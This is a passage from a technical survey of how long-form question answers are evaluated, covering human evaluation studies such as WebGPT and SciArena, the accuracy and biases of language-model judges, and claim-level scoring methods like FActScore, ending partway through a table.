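Krishna and colleagues concluded that human evaluation needs simpler tasks, such as judging one sentence at a time. OpenAI's WebGPT project instead made the task longer and gave judges sources to check.

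### WebGPT and judging by sources

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages from the pages it visits, and cite them in its answer. Their judges only had to decide whether a claim was supported, meaning that a reliable quoted source backed it up or that it was common knowledge. They did not have to find out whether the claim was true.

The 56 contractors who supplied the project's data usually had at least a bachelor's degree, so "crowdworkers", as later papers call them, is a loose description. Comparing two answers took them about ten minutes and had seven steps:

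1. Flag the question if it makes no sense or should not have an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its sources.
3. Rate how trustworthy those sources are.
4. Mark how well the sources support each claim, and whether the claim is relevant.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, useful information and coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and rate which answer is more useful overall.

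The instructions for the last step gave a rough order of priority, with unsupported information first, then whether the answer dealt with the core question, and usually irrelevant material last. But for most of the project, only the final rating was required in 90% of comparisons, so many ratings may not be based on the whole procedure.

Two contractors agreed 73% of the time, and a contractor and a researcher agreed 74% of the time. Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement when one person called a tie and the other did not. About a quarter of the project's comparisons between two model answers are ties, so two people guessing at those rates would score about 53% on this measure. Agreement of 73% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.4.

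#### Two comparisons with human answers

Nakano and colleagues had contractors compare their best system's answers to ELI5 questions with answers that other people had written using the same browser and the same kind of sources. The contractors preferred the system's answer 56% of the time. When they compared the system's answer with the highest-voted Reddit answer, they preferred the system's 69% of the time. Both figures count a tie as half a win.

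The second test used new contractors and short instructions, and the researchers removed all citations from the system's answers because Reddit answers rarely have any. They consider the first test more meaningful. Its judges had sources to check and detailed criteria to apply, and both answers were written in a similar style. Reddit users want original, simplified explanations, but the judges were not looking for these. Many ELI5 questions also attract only a few low-effort replies, which partly explains the 69%.

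Nakano and colleagues compare their system's 69% with the 23% for Krishna and colleagues' system, again counting ties as half a win. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one system was judged against the highest-voted human answer and the other against the longest, but differences in the test are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The researchers acknowledge that judging answers by their sources rewards a system for choosing passages that judges will find convincing, even if those passages misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The contractors also found it hard to spot subtle made-up claims.

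### Thirteen experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues argued that people without expertise can't reliably judge an answer on its own, or tell whether the documents supplied with it are any good. They therefore looked for three specialists in each of seven fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject. Thirty-five people tried the task, but only 13 both qualified and wanted to continue, which left three fields with a single expert. The experts earned $3.25 per question and said each one took 15 to 30 minutes, which comes to $6.50 to $13 an hour.

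There were 20 questions per field, all from Reddit. In 75 of the 140 pairs, the experts compared a highly upvoted human answer with one by GPT-3. In the other 65, they compared two human answers, one with more upvotes than the other. For each pair, they chose the better answer, said whether the choice was difficult, and explained it in a paragraph. This produced 260 judgements:

| Field | Experts | Preferred GPT-3 to the human | Preferred the higher-voted human answer | Kappa |
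|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 3 | 53.3% | 76.7% | 0.52 |
| Physics | 2 | 65% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% | 70% | – |
| Economics | 2 | 90% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% | 60% | – |
| Technology | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| History | 3 | 24.4% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Average of fields | | 61.8% | 62.4% | |

GPT-3 won 78 of 145 comparisons, or 54%, which is too close to half to show any preference. Xu and colleagues describe the 61.8% average as a slight preference for GPT-3, but that average gives the law expert's ten judgements as much weight as the three historians' 45.

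Preferences differed by field. The historians strongly preferred the human answers, which averaged 356 words in these pairs, compared with about 85 for GPT-3's. Length may explain some of that preference.

The comparison between pairs of human answers was meant as a sanity check. Experts tended to prefer the answer with more upvotes, but they chose the other more than a third of the time, so votes are only a rough guide to which answer an expert would choose as a reference. The experts also agreed with each other more often on these pairs than on pairs that included a GPT-3 answer.

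### The reasons judges gave

Xu and colleagues read 50 justifications by the experts and 50 by WebGPT's contractors to find out why evaluators chose the answers they did. For each justification, they noted which of nine qualities the evaluator mentioned and which had decided the choice.

Experts mentioned factuality in 36 justifications and contractors in 20. Completeness was decisive 12 times for experts and 6 times for contractors. Contractors were much more likely to choose an answer for its conciseness or specific detail, which people can judge without knowing the subject. Ease of understanding was decisive more often than any other quality, and equally often in both groups.

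Expertise helps evaluators notice errors and omissions. One expert noticed that a Reddit answer about blood clots wrongly said that blood thinners break clots down. Another preferred an answer about baldness that covered hormones and the environment to one that gave a single theory, but pointed out that both left out genetics. Someone relying on quoted sources would notice that omission only if the sources mentioned genetics.

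But the two groups' reasons are hard to compare. The experts' form had questions about factual errors, missed parts of the question, and whether the answer was easy to follow, but none about conciseness. The experts also wrote about 174 words per justification and the contractors 46, so the experts had room for more reasons. The two groups judged different questions, too. The difference in completeness, 12 against 6, could easily be chance. The difference in factuality is too large for that, but the form could explain part of it.

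WebGPT's short instructions defined coherence as "which answer is easier to follow", so Xu and colleagues are not quite right that no earlier work on long-form answers had evaluated ease of understanding. They have a stronger case for giving it more attention, because it often decided which answer judges chose.

### Marking the errors in an answer

The justification for a choice may not identify the faulty sentence. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) therefore had experts highlight errors in the text, as evaluators of machine translation already did. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, has 698 ELI5 questions from the same seven fields, each with the highest-voted Reddit answer and an answer by GPT-4.

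The experts, three per field, marked about 1,800 errors and explained each one. They looked for false assumptions in the question and four faults in the answers: factual errors, irrelevant material, missing information, and unhelpful examples or links. About 35% of the errors were single phrases, 40% were whole sentences and 25% were longer.

One Reddit answer about why some countries can't build nuclear weapons calls uranium a fairly rare element, which an expert marked as false. The answer's main point, that a bomb needs a lot of a much rarer isotope, could still be correct. An overall verdict on the answer would not separate the error from the main point.

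Missing information is harder to mark, because there are no words to highlight. The experts instead marked the sentence that should have said more, or sometimes the entire answer. Their complaints can be debatable. One expert criticized an explanation of copyright for omitting creative works other than music and lyrics, although it later adds that copyright covers images such as album covers.

For factual errors, irrelevance and missing information, Sachdeva and colleagues then calculated a score:

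score = 1 − (sentences with an error / all sentences)

An answer with one false sentence out of ten scores 0.9 for factuality, whether that sentence is an aside or the answer's main point. Both the human and the GPT-4 answers scored high on factuality and relevance but low on completeness and references. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links, while Reddit users tended to go off topic. About 40% of the questions in technology and economics rested on a false assumption.

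#### A reversal in history

The experts also chose the better answer in each pair, preferring GPT-4's 80.7% of the time on average and 91% in history. Xu and colleagues' history experts had chosen GPT-3's answers in only 24.4% of comparisons.

GPT-4 is a much better model than GPT-3, but the two studies also differed in other ways, so the reversal is an unreliable measure of how much the models had improved. Sachdeva and colleagues told GPT-4 to write for laypeople and to match the length of the Reddit answer, so the historians no longer compared a short answer with one four times as long. Sachdeva's team took all their questions from ELI5, while Xu and colleagues had also used a specialist history forum.

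Marking errors did not improve agreement among the experts. Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement on overall preference for about 15% of the questions, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. It averaged 0.36 and ranged from 0.59 in law to 0.01 in physics. The physics figure is very rough because the sample included only about 14 physics questions. If it is close to correct, though, the 67% preference for GPT-4 in physics depends heavily on which physicists took part.

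### Researchers as voters

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets researchers ask their own questions. Its website searches the scientific literature and gives the same 30 passages to two language models chosen at random. Each model writes an answer with citations, and the researcher votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The site removes bold text, bullet points and similar formatting so that appearance influences the vote less.

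By January 2026 it had 20,832 votes, of which only 587 (2.8%) were for "both bad". Krishna and colleagues' volunteers had no such option and could report only in interviews that some pairs contained two very poor answers.

The first phase involved 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. For 400 of the comparisons, Zhao and colleagues asked a second expert with a closely related background to vote independently. The two experts agreed 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.76. When researchers judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

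That is much better agreement than in the two studies of Reddit questions. It probably helped that the experts were matched more closely to the subjects and that both answers had the same sources and formatting. Some of the comparisons were also easy. Based on the site's ratings and the usual Elo scale, its best model would beat its worst about 86% of the time.

The public can also vote on the site, and three of the paper's authors checked a sample of 150 of these votes. They set aside 17 because they did not know the subject. Of the other 133, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. They could see each vote before judging it, which may have made them lenient.

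#### Length and citations

Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much features such as length affect votes. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and turns the difference into a probability of winning:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γd)))

Here a and b are the two models' strengths, d is the difference between their answers in a feature such as length, and γ is the effect of that difference. For length, γ was 0.141, compared with 0.33 in Search Arena, a similar site for general web searches. If two equally strong models give answers that differ by one unit of length, the longer answer has a 54% chance of winning, compared with 58% in Search Arena.

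The results differ more for citations. In SciArena, citations that supported the text helped an answer (γ = 0.155), and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it about as much (−0.154). Search Arena's users rewarded supporting and irrelevant citations about equally, at 0.29 and 0.27. Researchers may therefore pay attention to whether a citation supports the text. But answers with bad citations may also be worse in other ways, and the voters may have reacted to those.

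Experts' judgements can also depend on how close the question is to their own work. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts reviewed the cases in which their scores for a long report differed most from a language model's. After reading the model's reasoning, they could keep their own judgement or switch to the model's, and they switched more often when the topic was near their specialty but outside it. They may have been correcting their own mistakes, or accepting an argument they were less able to check.

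### One overall score or several

Xu and colleagues conclude that an overall score for answer quality "is not meaningful" and recommend scoring qualities such as factuality and completeness separately. Two experts can both be right about an answer and still disagree about which quality matters more. In their study, two physicists compared two explanations of how a speaker can play many frequencies at once, one of which likened sound to waves meeting on an ocean. The first physicist rejected that explanation because ocean waves and sound waves move differently, while the second chose it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp.

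Separate scores would preserve that information. They would also show when a change improves one quality but worsens another. For example, Krishna and colleagues' volunteers preferred one setting of the system for relevance and a different one for coherence.

But anyone choosing between two systems eventually has to weigh the qualities against each other, and fixed weights do this badly. Sachdeva and colleagues calculate an overall score by adding up the scores for factuality, relevance, completeness and references, plus one point if the expert preferred the answer. A wrong dose in one sentence of medical advice therefore lowers the score as much as one irrelevant sentence does. A person giving an overall preference can reject an answer over the wrong dose and ignore the irrelevant sentence.

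Overall preference can also reflect qualities that nobody scored. In another part of the same study, annotators compared original answers with versions that a language model had revised to be more complete. For 50 ELI5 questions, they found the two versions equally comprehensive 38% of the time but always preferred the revised version overall, so something other than completeness must have decided their preference when the two were equally comprehensive.

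WebGPT provides weaker evidence for the same view. Nakano and colleagues trained their model of human preferences on the final ratings alone, and adding some of the more detailed judgements did not significantly improve its predictions. This suggests that the detailed judgements added little information about preference beyond the final ratings, but it does not show that the final ratings were a good guide to accuracy.

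Scoring each aspect of an answer separately does not guarantee agreement either. In *MARO* (2026), a study of questions about Korean policy reports, six people graded answers on correctness alone. Two reviewers gave the same grade only 50.8% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.354. Four of the six considered one system more correct, and two favoured the other. Exact agreement is harder to reach on a graded scale than in a choice between two answers, but weighted kappa, which partly accounts for this, was still low.

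Xu and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too strong. The researchers who judged answers for SciArena had stable overall preferences and usually agreed with each other, which would be unlikely if asking which answer is better overall were meaningless. The problem with an overall score is that it hides the judges' reasons. If judges prefer a system 60% of the time, it may be slightly better for everyone, or it may be better for readers who want a clear picture and worse for those who want precision. WebGPT's full procedure can distinguish these cases because it collects separate ratings before the final one.

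## Language models as judges of long answers

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, but language models can compare answers cheaply. In *LFQA-E*, GPT-4o compared 6,130 pairs of English answers for $35.60, or about half a cent each. A model is only useful as a judge if it usually picks the answer that a person would.

### Training a judge on human choices

One way to build a judge is to train a model on comparisons that people have already made. Xu and colleagues did this with WebGPT's 17,598 comparisons, after removing the ties. They used Longformer, a small model (176 million parameters) that can read long texts. It reads a question and one answer and produces a score, s. The scores of two answers give the probability that a person prefers answer 1:

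P(answer 1) = exp(s1) / (exp(s1) + exp(s2))

loss = −log P(the answer the person chose)

Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Suppose the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, so P(answer 1) is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose answer 1 and 1.31 if they chose answer 2, and training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same loss, because it depends only on the difference between them. Scores from such a model can therefore be used to rank answers to a question, but not to determine whether an answer is good.

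The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 curie, a model with an estimated 6 billion parameters, which read both answers together and named the better one. The table shows how often each judge matched the human choice, in percent:

| Judge | Experts | WebGPT, human and model | WebGPT, two models | C-REALM, human and model | C-REALM, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 62 |
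| GPT-3 curie | 69 | 55 | 59 | 60 | 51 |
| Longer answer | 68 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 48 |

These results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest. Longformer did better than ROUGE in every setting, but neither model was clearly better at predicting the experts' choices than simply picking the longer answer. Both models also did poorly on WebGPT's pairs, although their training data came from the same project. WebGPT's raters often disagreed, so the models learned from inconsistent examples.

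### Prompting a general model

The other way is to give a general language model the question and both answers and ask which is better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt, which instructs the model to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the use of citations, and to reply with only "A" or "B". Other prompts add a reference answer, allow ties, or require reasoning before the verdict.

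Asking for reasoning helps some models more than others. In *LFQA-E*, Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, judged English answers with 63.5% accuracy when asked for reasoning and 57.3% when asked only for a verdict. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed.

### Judging against a reference answer

*LFQA-E* tests judges of both kinds on 1,618 questions and 7,323 comparisons, of which 1,193 are in Chinese. Every language-model judge receives a reference answer. The human answers in each pair had similar upvote counts or exam marks, to make the choice difficult.

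The annotators listed the key information in the reference, looked for it in both answers, and chose the answer that contained more of it, or called a tie. A correct and useful point that was missing from the reference therefore did not count in an answer's favor. For the English questions, the reference was the top-ranked Reddit answer, which experts had checked to make sure it covered the key points.

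These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

| Judge | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer | 42.8 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
| Auto-J, a trained judge | 66.8 | 51.9 | 59.4 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 62.5 |

OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average score of the 17 methods in the main comparison, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher in an additional test. Three annotators with doctorates, hired as a human baseline, scored roughly 73 to 80, depending on the language and the measure.

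The judges rarely recognized ties. GPT-4o did best, but it found only 9.2% of them in English and 14.6% in Chinese. These misses explain little of the gap to the human baseline. ROUGE almost never produces a tie, and leaving out the tied pairs raises its average only from 52.6% to 55.7%, so ties must be about 6% of the comparisons. Even without them, o1-mini reaches only 65.8%.

One of the paper's examples shows that a judge can make mistakes even when given a reference answer. The question is how police track down a criminal during a manhunt. The reference recommends looking for people the suspect relies on, using local television, scanning license plates and searching social media. One answer covers the suspect's friends and family, roadblocks, card use and social media. The other covers phone tracking, public appeals, cameras and dogs. GPT-4o chose the second and credited it with a point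 about the suspect's connections, which only the first answer makes. It also marked the first answer down for mentioning credit cards, which it said the reference calls ineffective, although the reference doesn't mention them.

Some of the other failures probably reflect unusable output rather than poor judgment. With the temperature set to 0, which removes the randomness from a model's output, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 2.7% in English and o1-mini's to 5.8% in Chinese. *LFQA-E* attributes this to reasoning models needing room to explore. But guessing at random would score nearly 50%, so most of the outputs must have contained no usable verdict.

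The model-written answers in the comparisons also come from older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, because the researchers expected annotators to have trouble telling stronger models' answers apart. *LFQA-E* is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would compare two answers from 2026.

*LFQA-E* also tested prompted models on the experts' comparisons from Xu and colleagues' study. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 70.0% of them and GPT-5 on 68.9%. Neither did better than GPT-3 curie, a much weaker model, did in 2023, or than picking the longer answer. The set is small, so differences of a few points mean little.

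### Predicting forum votes

Jahan and colleagues compiled LFQA-HP-1M from 1.3 million existing preferences between answers to about 300,000 questions. The preferences come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots, and from Xu and colleagues' collection.

The experiments used a sample of about 5,000 pairs. About 70% came from the two forums, where nobody compared the two answers directly. These preferences are inferred from vote scores and posting times, as in the Stanford Human Preferences Dataset, so they reflect popularity more than accuracy.

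Jahan and colleagues then compared prompted models with a much simpler method. They gave every answer nine scores, for qualities such as coherence and factuality, and fitted a logistic regression to the differences:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w × (A's score − B's score)))

Among the qualities, coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest positive weights, while factuality had a weight near zero (0.05), perhaps because voters rarely check facts. Relevance had a negative weight (−0.31). The researchers suggest that long-winded answers score high on relevance but put readers off.

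| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the sample | 66.4% |
| Logistic regression on nine scores | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o, with definitions of the nine qualities | 69.8% |

The test set seems to have had about 1,400 pairs, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. Language models supply at least six of the regression's nine inputs, including the scores for coherence, completeness and relevance, which have the largest weights. So although the paper concludes that a simple, transparent model can match the best language models, the regression is better described as a transparent way of combining several judgments by language models. It is still useful because a developer can see which quality decided a comparison.

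### More detailed instructions

Judges can also score one answer at a time. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,236 answers by seven language models, and people rated 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The questions came from ASQA, ANTIQUE (open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers) and WikiEval (factual questions based on Wikipedia).

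The researchers compared a GPT-4 judge that had general instructions with one that had more detailed, "fine-grained" instructions. These are the rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Dataset | ROUGE-L | General instructions | Fine-grained instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| WikiEval | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

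Detailed instructions clearly helped on ASQA. On ANTIQUE, they raised the overall correlation only slightly, but part of that correlation comes from telling strong models from weak ones. Among answers by the same model, the average rose from 0.61 to 0.71. On WikiEval, detailed instructions did not help, and ROUGE-L did slightly better than either judge. WikiEval's questions have fairly fixed answers, so a good answer shares many words with the reference.

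The paper's advice to use fine-grained scoring is therefore reasonable for open or ambiguous questions but not a general rule. Xian and colleagues also tried nine orders of the prompt's parts (task, data, output format and criteria) and found that none worked best for all seven models' answers.

Scores that a language model gives under different prompts are not comparable. On the same answers, a short prompt led to noticeably more scores above 4 out of 5 than a longer one. Most of the model's scores were near 3, whereas most human scores were near 5.

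### What sways a judge

Irrelevant details, such as which answer comes first, affect language models' judgments. Researchers have measured several of these biases, but not always in a way that isolates them.

#### The order of the answers

Jahan and colleagues swapped the two answers and checked whether accuracy changed. GPT-4o's rose by half a point, and the other two models' fell by about two points. These small changes don't show that the verdicts were consistent, because accuracy can stay the same while many verdicts change, if about as many become right as become wrong.

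A language model's verdict can depend on the order in which it sees two texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no ties allowed. The share of pairs for which a judge picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, compared with 50% expected from random choice.

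Position bias usually favours the first answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested judges in five languages and found this on average for every language and criterion. In English, when each pair was judged in both orders, judges picked whichever answer came first both times for 18.9% of pairs and whichever came second both times for 2.2%.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) takes the common precaution of running every comparison with the answers in both orders. It counts a win only if the two verdicts agree, and treats contradictory verdicts as ties. This prevents order from favoring one system, but at the flip rates measured on summaries, a quarter to half of all comparisons would end as ties, even if people could easily choose between the answers.

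#### Length

In Jahan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o chose the longer answer in 248 of its disagreements with people and the shorter one in 171. Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors were similar, and Llama 4's were more balanced. The researchers call GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash biased towards length, but the counts alone don't prove this. If people in the sample usually preferred the shorter answer, even a judge that ignored length would favour the longer one in most of its errors.

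Hou and colleagues used a better method, estimating the effect of each feature of an answer while holding the others constant. They had four open models judge 12,249 pairs of answers that researchers had already compared on SciArena. Length had no significant effect on the researchers' verdicts. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 strongly favored longer answers, while Skywork-Critic, a model trained specifically as a judge, was nearly neutral. Adding a sentence to the prompt to counteract length bias left at least 97% of the models' verdicts unchanged.

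The model judges also gave citations too much weight compared with people. Increasing the variety of an answer's sources by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning by 1.8 points with people and by 5 to 7.5 points with the models. The people could open the sources but the models could not, so the models may have been rewarding the appearance of good research.

Xian and colleagues contradict themselves about length bias in judges based on language models. They report no significant bias in their introduction, but write in their conclusion that the judges tend to favour longer answers. Their results support the conclusion, at least for ANTIQUE, where the models' scores rose more with length than the human ratings did.

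#### A judge's own answers

Xian and colleagues also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 judge answers that included their own. Each favoured its own answers. In one matchup, for example, Gemini gave itself a win rate of 47%, while the other two judges gave it 26%. But all three judges ranked the models in the same order. Self-preference may matter little when one system is clearly better, but it could decide a close contest.

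*Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports no leniency among newer judges toward models from their own provider. Its evidence is that each judge agreed least with the experts when marking those models. That alone doesn't rule out leniency, because overly generous marks would also lower agreement with the experts.

#### Circular choices and misspellings

A consistent judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Jahan and colleagues found that GPT-4o broke this rule in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 15.3%. Choosing the preferred answer in each pair at random would break it a quarter of the time, so all three judges were more consistent than chance, but a ranking built from Gemini's verdicts could depend on which pairs of answers were compared.

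The researchers also altered answers using programs designed to fool a small classifier. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.6%, and misspelling important words lowered it by 10.7%, from about 69% to 62%. They treat these drops as a weakness because the meaning stays the same. But readers might also think less of an explanation with misspelled key terms, and the researchers didn't ask people to judge the altered answers.

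### Newer judges

Most of the models in these studies are old by late-2026 standards, and tests of newer ones mostly use other kinds of text. The closest test to long-form question answering is SciArena-Eval, which Zhao and colleagues built from researchers' votes on SciArena. The best judge they report, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of the votes.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on much longer texts, averaging over 9,000 tokens. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes research reports, literature surveys, stories and medical reviews. Qwen3-Max with reference material scored highest, at 67.4%. GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt scored only 46.1%, lower than an open Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters.

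Chen, Dong and colleagues compare these results with a random baseline of 50%, which is too high for some of the tasks. They count a judge's tied scores for two reports as an error unless the human scores were also tied, and they count refusals and texts that are too long for the model as errors too. An accuracy below 50% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 was worse than random guessing at choosing the better text.

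However, GPT-5.2 was very sensitive to the order of the answers. When the order changed, its judgments were contradictory in 55.6% of pairs on the medical reviews and 46.0% on the stories. The figures for Kimi-K2.6 were 23.3% and 10.6%. Order bias varies greatly between models and still affects newer ones.

References raised the average score, but mostly on a task that required checking whether a final answer was correct, where accuracy rose from 55% to 82%. They helped much less with research reports. One report was supposed to explain how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation is uncertain. It contained about 12,000 tokens on software and general background but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

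Even the most capable models have trouble predicting some human preferences. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that contained advertising. The best single judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, matched only about half of the human choices between A, B and a tie. Opinions about advertising are a matter of taste, so this result is weak evidence of how well models judge explanations of science.

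### How much of the gap is human disagreement

No judge could match every human choice, because people sometimes disagree. On SciArena, two experts agreed 82% of the time. We can use that rate to estimate the highest score a judge could reach there.

Suppose first that experts make random slips, equally often on every pair, and each picks the better answer with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

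p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts each independently pick the better answer 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of pairs, and a judge that was always right would match 90% of their votes. If instead 64% of the pairs are obvious and the other 36% are pure matters of taste, two experts would still agree 82% of the time (64% plus half of 36%), but no judge could match more than 82% of the votes. The real limit is probably between 82% and 90%.

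By this estimate, human disagreement accounts for 10 to 18 of the 35 points by which o3 falls short of 100%, or roughly 30% to 50% of the gap. The rest is the judge's failure to predict what researchers prefer. The estimate is rough because the experts could also vote for a tie or for "both bad", and because they may agree with each other more often than SciArena's public voters do.

The same calculation isn't possible for LFQA-HP-1M because nobody measured how often people would agree with the choices inferred from forum votes, so GPT-4o's 69% could be close to the limit or far below it. On *LFQA-E*, the human baseline is at least ten points above GPT-5, so disagreement among people can't explain the whole gap there either.

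Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same material. Five language models and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. These are the average correlations between two raters:

| Criterion | Two people | A model and a person | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable language | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
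| Made-up content | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Meets the requirements of the task | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

On the first two criteria, models agreed with people only about 60% as well as people agreed with each other. The figure was 88% for whether an answer met the task's requirements, which is easier to check. The models also agreed with each other at least as much as people did. A panel of models can therefore be unanimous and still disagree with human readers, and averaging their judgments won't remove a bias they share.

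Mukherjee and colleagues also point out that comparing judges with the average of several people's ratings can make them look better than they are, because an average is less noisy than one person's ratings and so easier to match. On the third criterion, comparing models with the average of the three people raises their correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, which seems to put them above the human level of 0.47. This may explain why judges in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) agreed with the majority of the annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other. A fair test would compare each annotator with the majority of the others.

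Judges seem more reliable when they have something definite to check. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), panels of people and language models scored answers to questions about software code, and their scores correlated at 0.92 or higher for short, medium and long answers. In *Legal Research Bench*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked answers against separate rubric items instead of choosing between whole answers, and their agreement with experts reached a kappa of about 0.72.

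## Scoring answers by their facts, citations and rubric items

Several scoring methods have judges make many small, definite checks, such as whether the answer mentions a certain fact or whether a source supports a certain claim, instead of giving one verdict on the whole answer. The score is the total or average of the results.

### Short answers that a reader can recover

Stelmakh and colleagues built ASQA from 6,316 ambiguous questions that earlier researchers had split into clearer ones, each with its own short answer. For example, "Who ruled France in 1830?" becomes two questions, one answered by Charles X and the other by Louis-Philippe. A good long answer to the original question should let a reader answer both.

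ASQA measures this in two ways. STR-EM is the share of the short answers that appear word for word in the long answer. For Disambig-F1, a small language model trained on SQuAD plays the reader. It gets the long answer and each clearer question, and picks out a short answer. The program then compares that with the correct one by shared words:

Disambig-F1 = average over all questions of [(1/n) × Σ F1(recovered answer i, correct answer i)]

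DR = √(Disambig-F1 × ROUGE-L)

Here n is the number of clearer questions. If an answer mentions only Charles X, the model can recover one of the two short answers, so Disambig-F1 is 0.5. If the answer's ROUGE-L is 0.4, its DR score is 0.45. Multiplying the two measures penalizes a text that does well on only one of them. Repeating the question eight times scores 15.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L but 1.5 on DR.

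Stelmakh and colleagues compared four systems and two groups of human writers on 45 questions. DR had a correlation of 0.95 with people's overall preferences, against 0.82 for ROUGE-L. But these correlations rest on six averages, one for each system or group, and the human writers were far ahead of the systems, so most sensible measures would have done well. For single answers by newer models, Xian and colleagues found that STR-EM, a simple text search, had a correlation of only 0.41 with human ratings. Disambig-F1, which uses a model to read the answer, had a correlation of only 0.23, perhaps because the model makes mistakes when one text contains several short answers.

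Both measures also reward only recall. A 197-word Wikipedia passage scored higher on Disambig-F1 than a 63-word answer a model wrote from retrieved text (25.8 against 21.2), but people slightly preferred the shorter answer.

This method doesn't work for most "why" questions, because they have no fixed list of short answers. Stelmakh and colleagues give the example of a question about how different animals perceive different colours, which people could answer in many ways. A list of key terms wouldn't help much either, since an explanation depends on how it connects the facts. For example, an answer can mention the moon, gravity and the tides but get the direction of the pull wrong.

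### Checking claims one at a time

Without a list of right answers, a program can still check what an answer claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, did this for biographies written by language models. A model splits the text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each. For each fact, the program retrieves passages from a chosen source, here Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support it:

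FActScore = supported facts / all facts

The final score is the average over all answers except refusals. Whole sentences are too coarse to judge as supported or unsupported, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

When people checked the facts, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, scored 71.5%. Two annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on the system. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers automated it. The best automatic version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score.

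A total can be accurate even if many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at checking individual facts, but it mostly erred by accepting unsupported ones, so it scored two of the three systems too high. The smaller model, combined with a second check, made more mistakes, but they tended to cancel out.

#### Full marks for three trivial claims

FActScore measures only precision. Suppose a system is asked how jellyfish function without brains and answers, "Jellyfish are animals. They live in water. They have no brain." The answer gets full marks because all three claims are true, even though it explains nothing. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, point out that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times would also earn a perfect score. Models they trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily exceeded 80%.

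Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use a score that also includes recall:

recall = supported claims / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the median number of claims in the answers of all the models tested, which was 21 for ELI5. These invented answers show the effect:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
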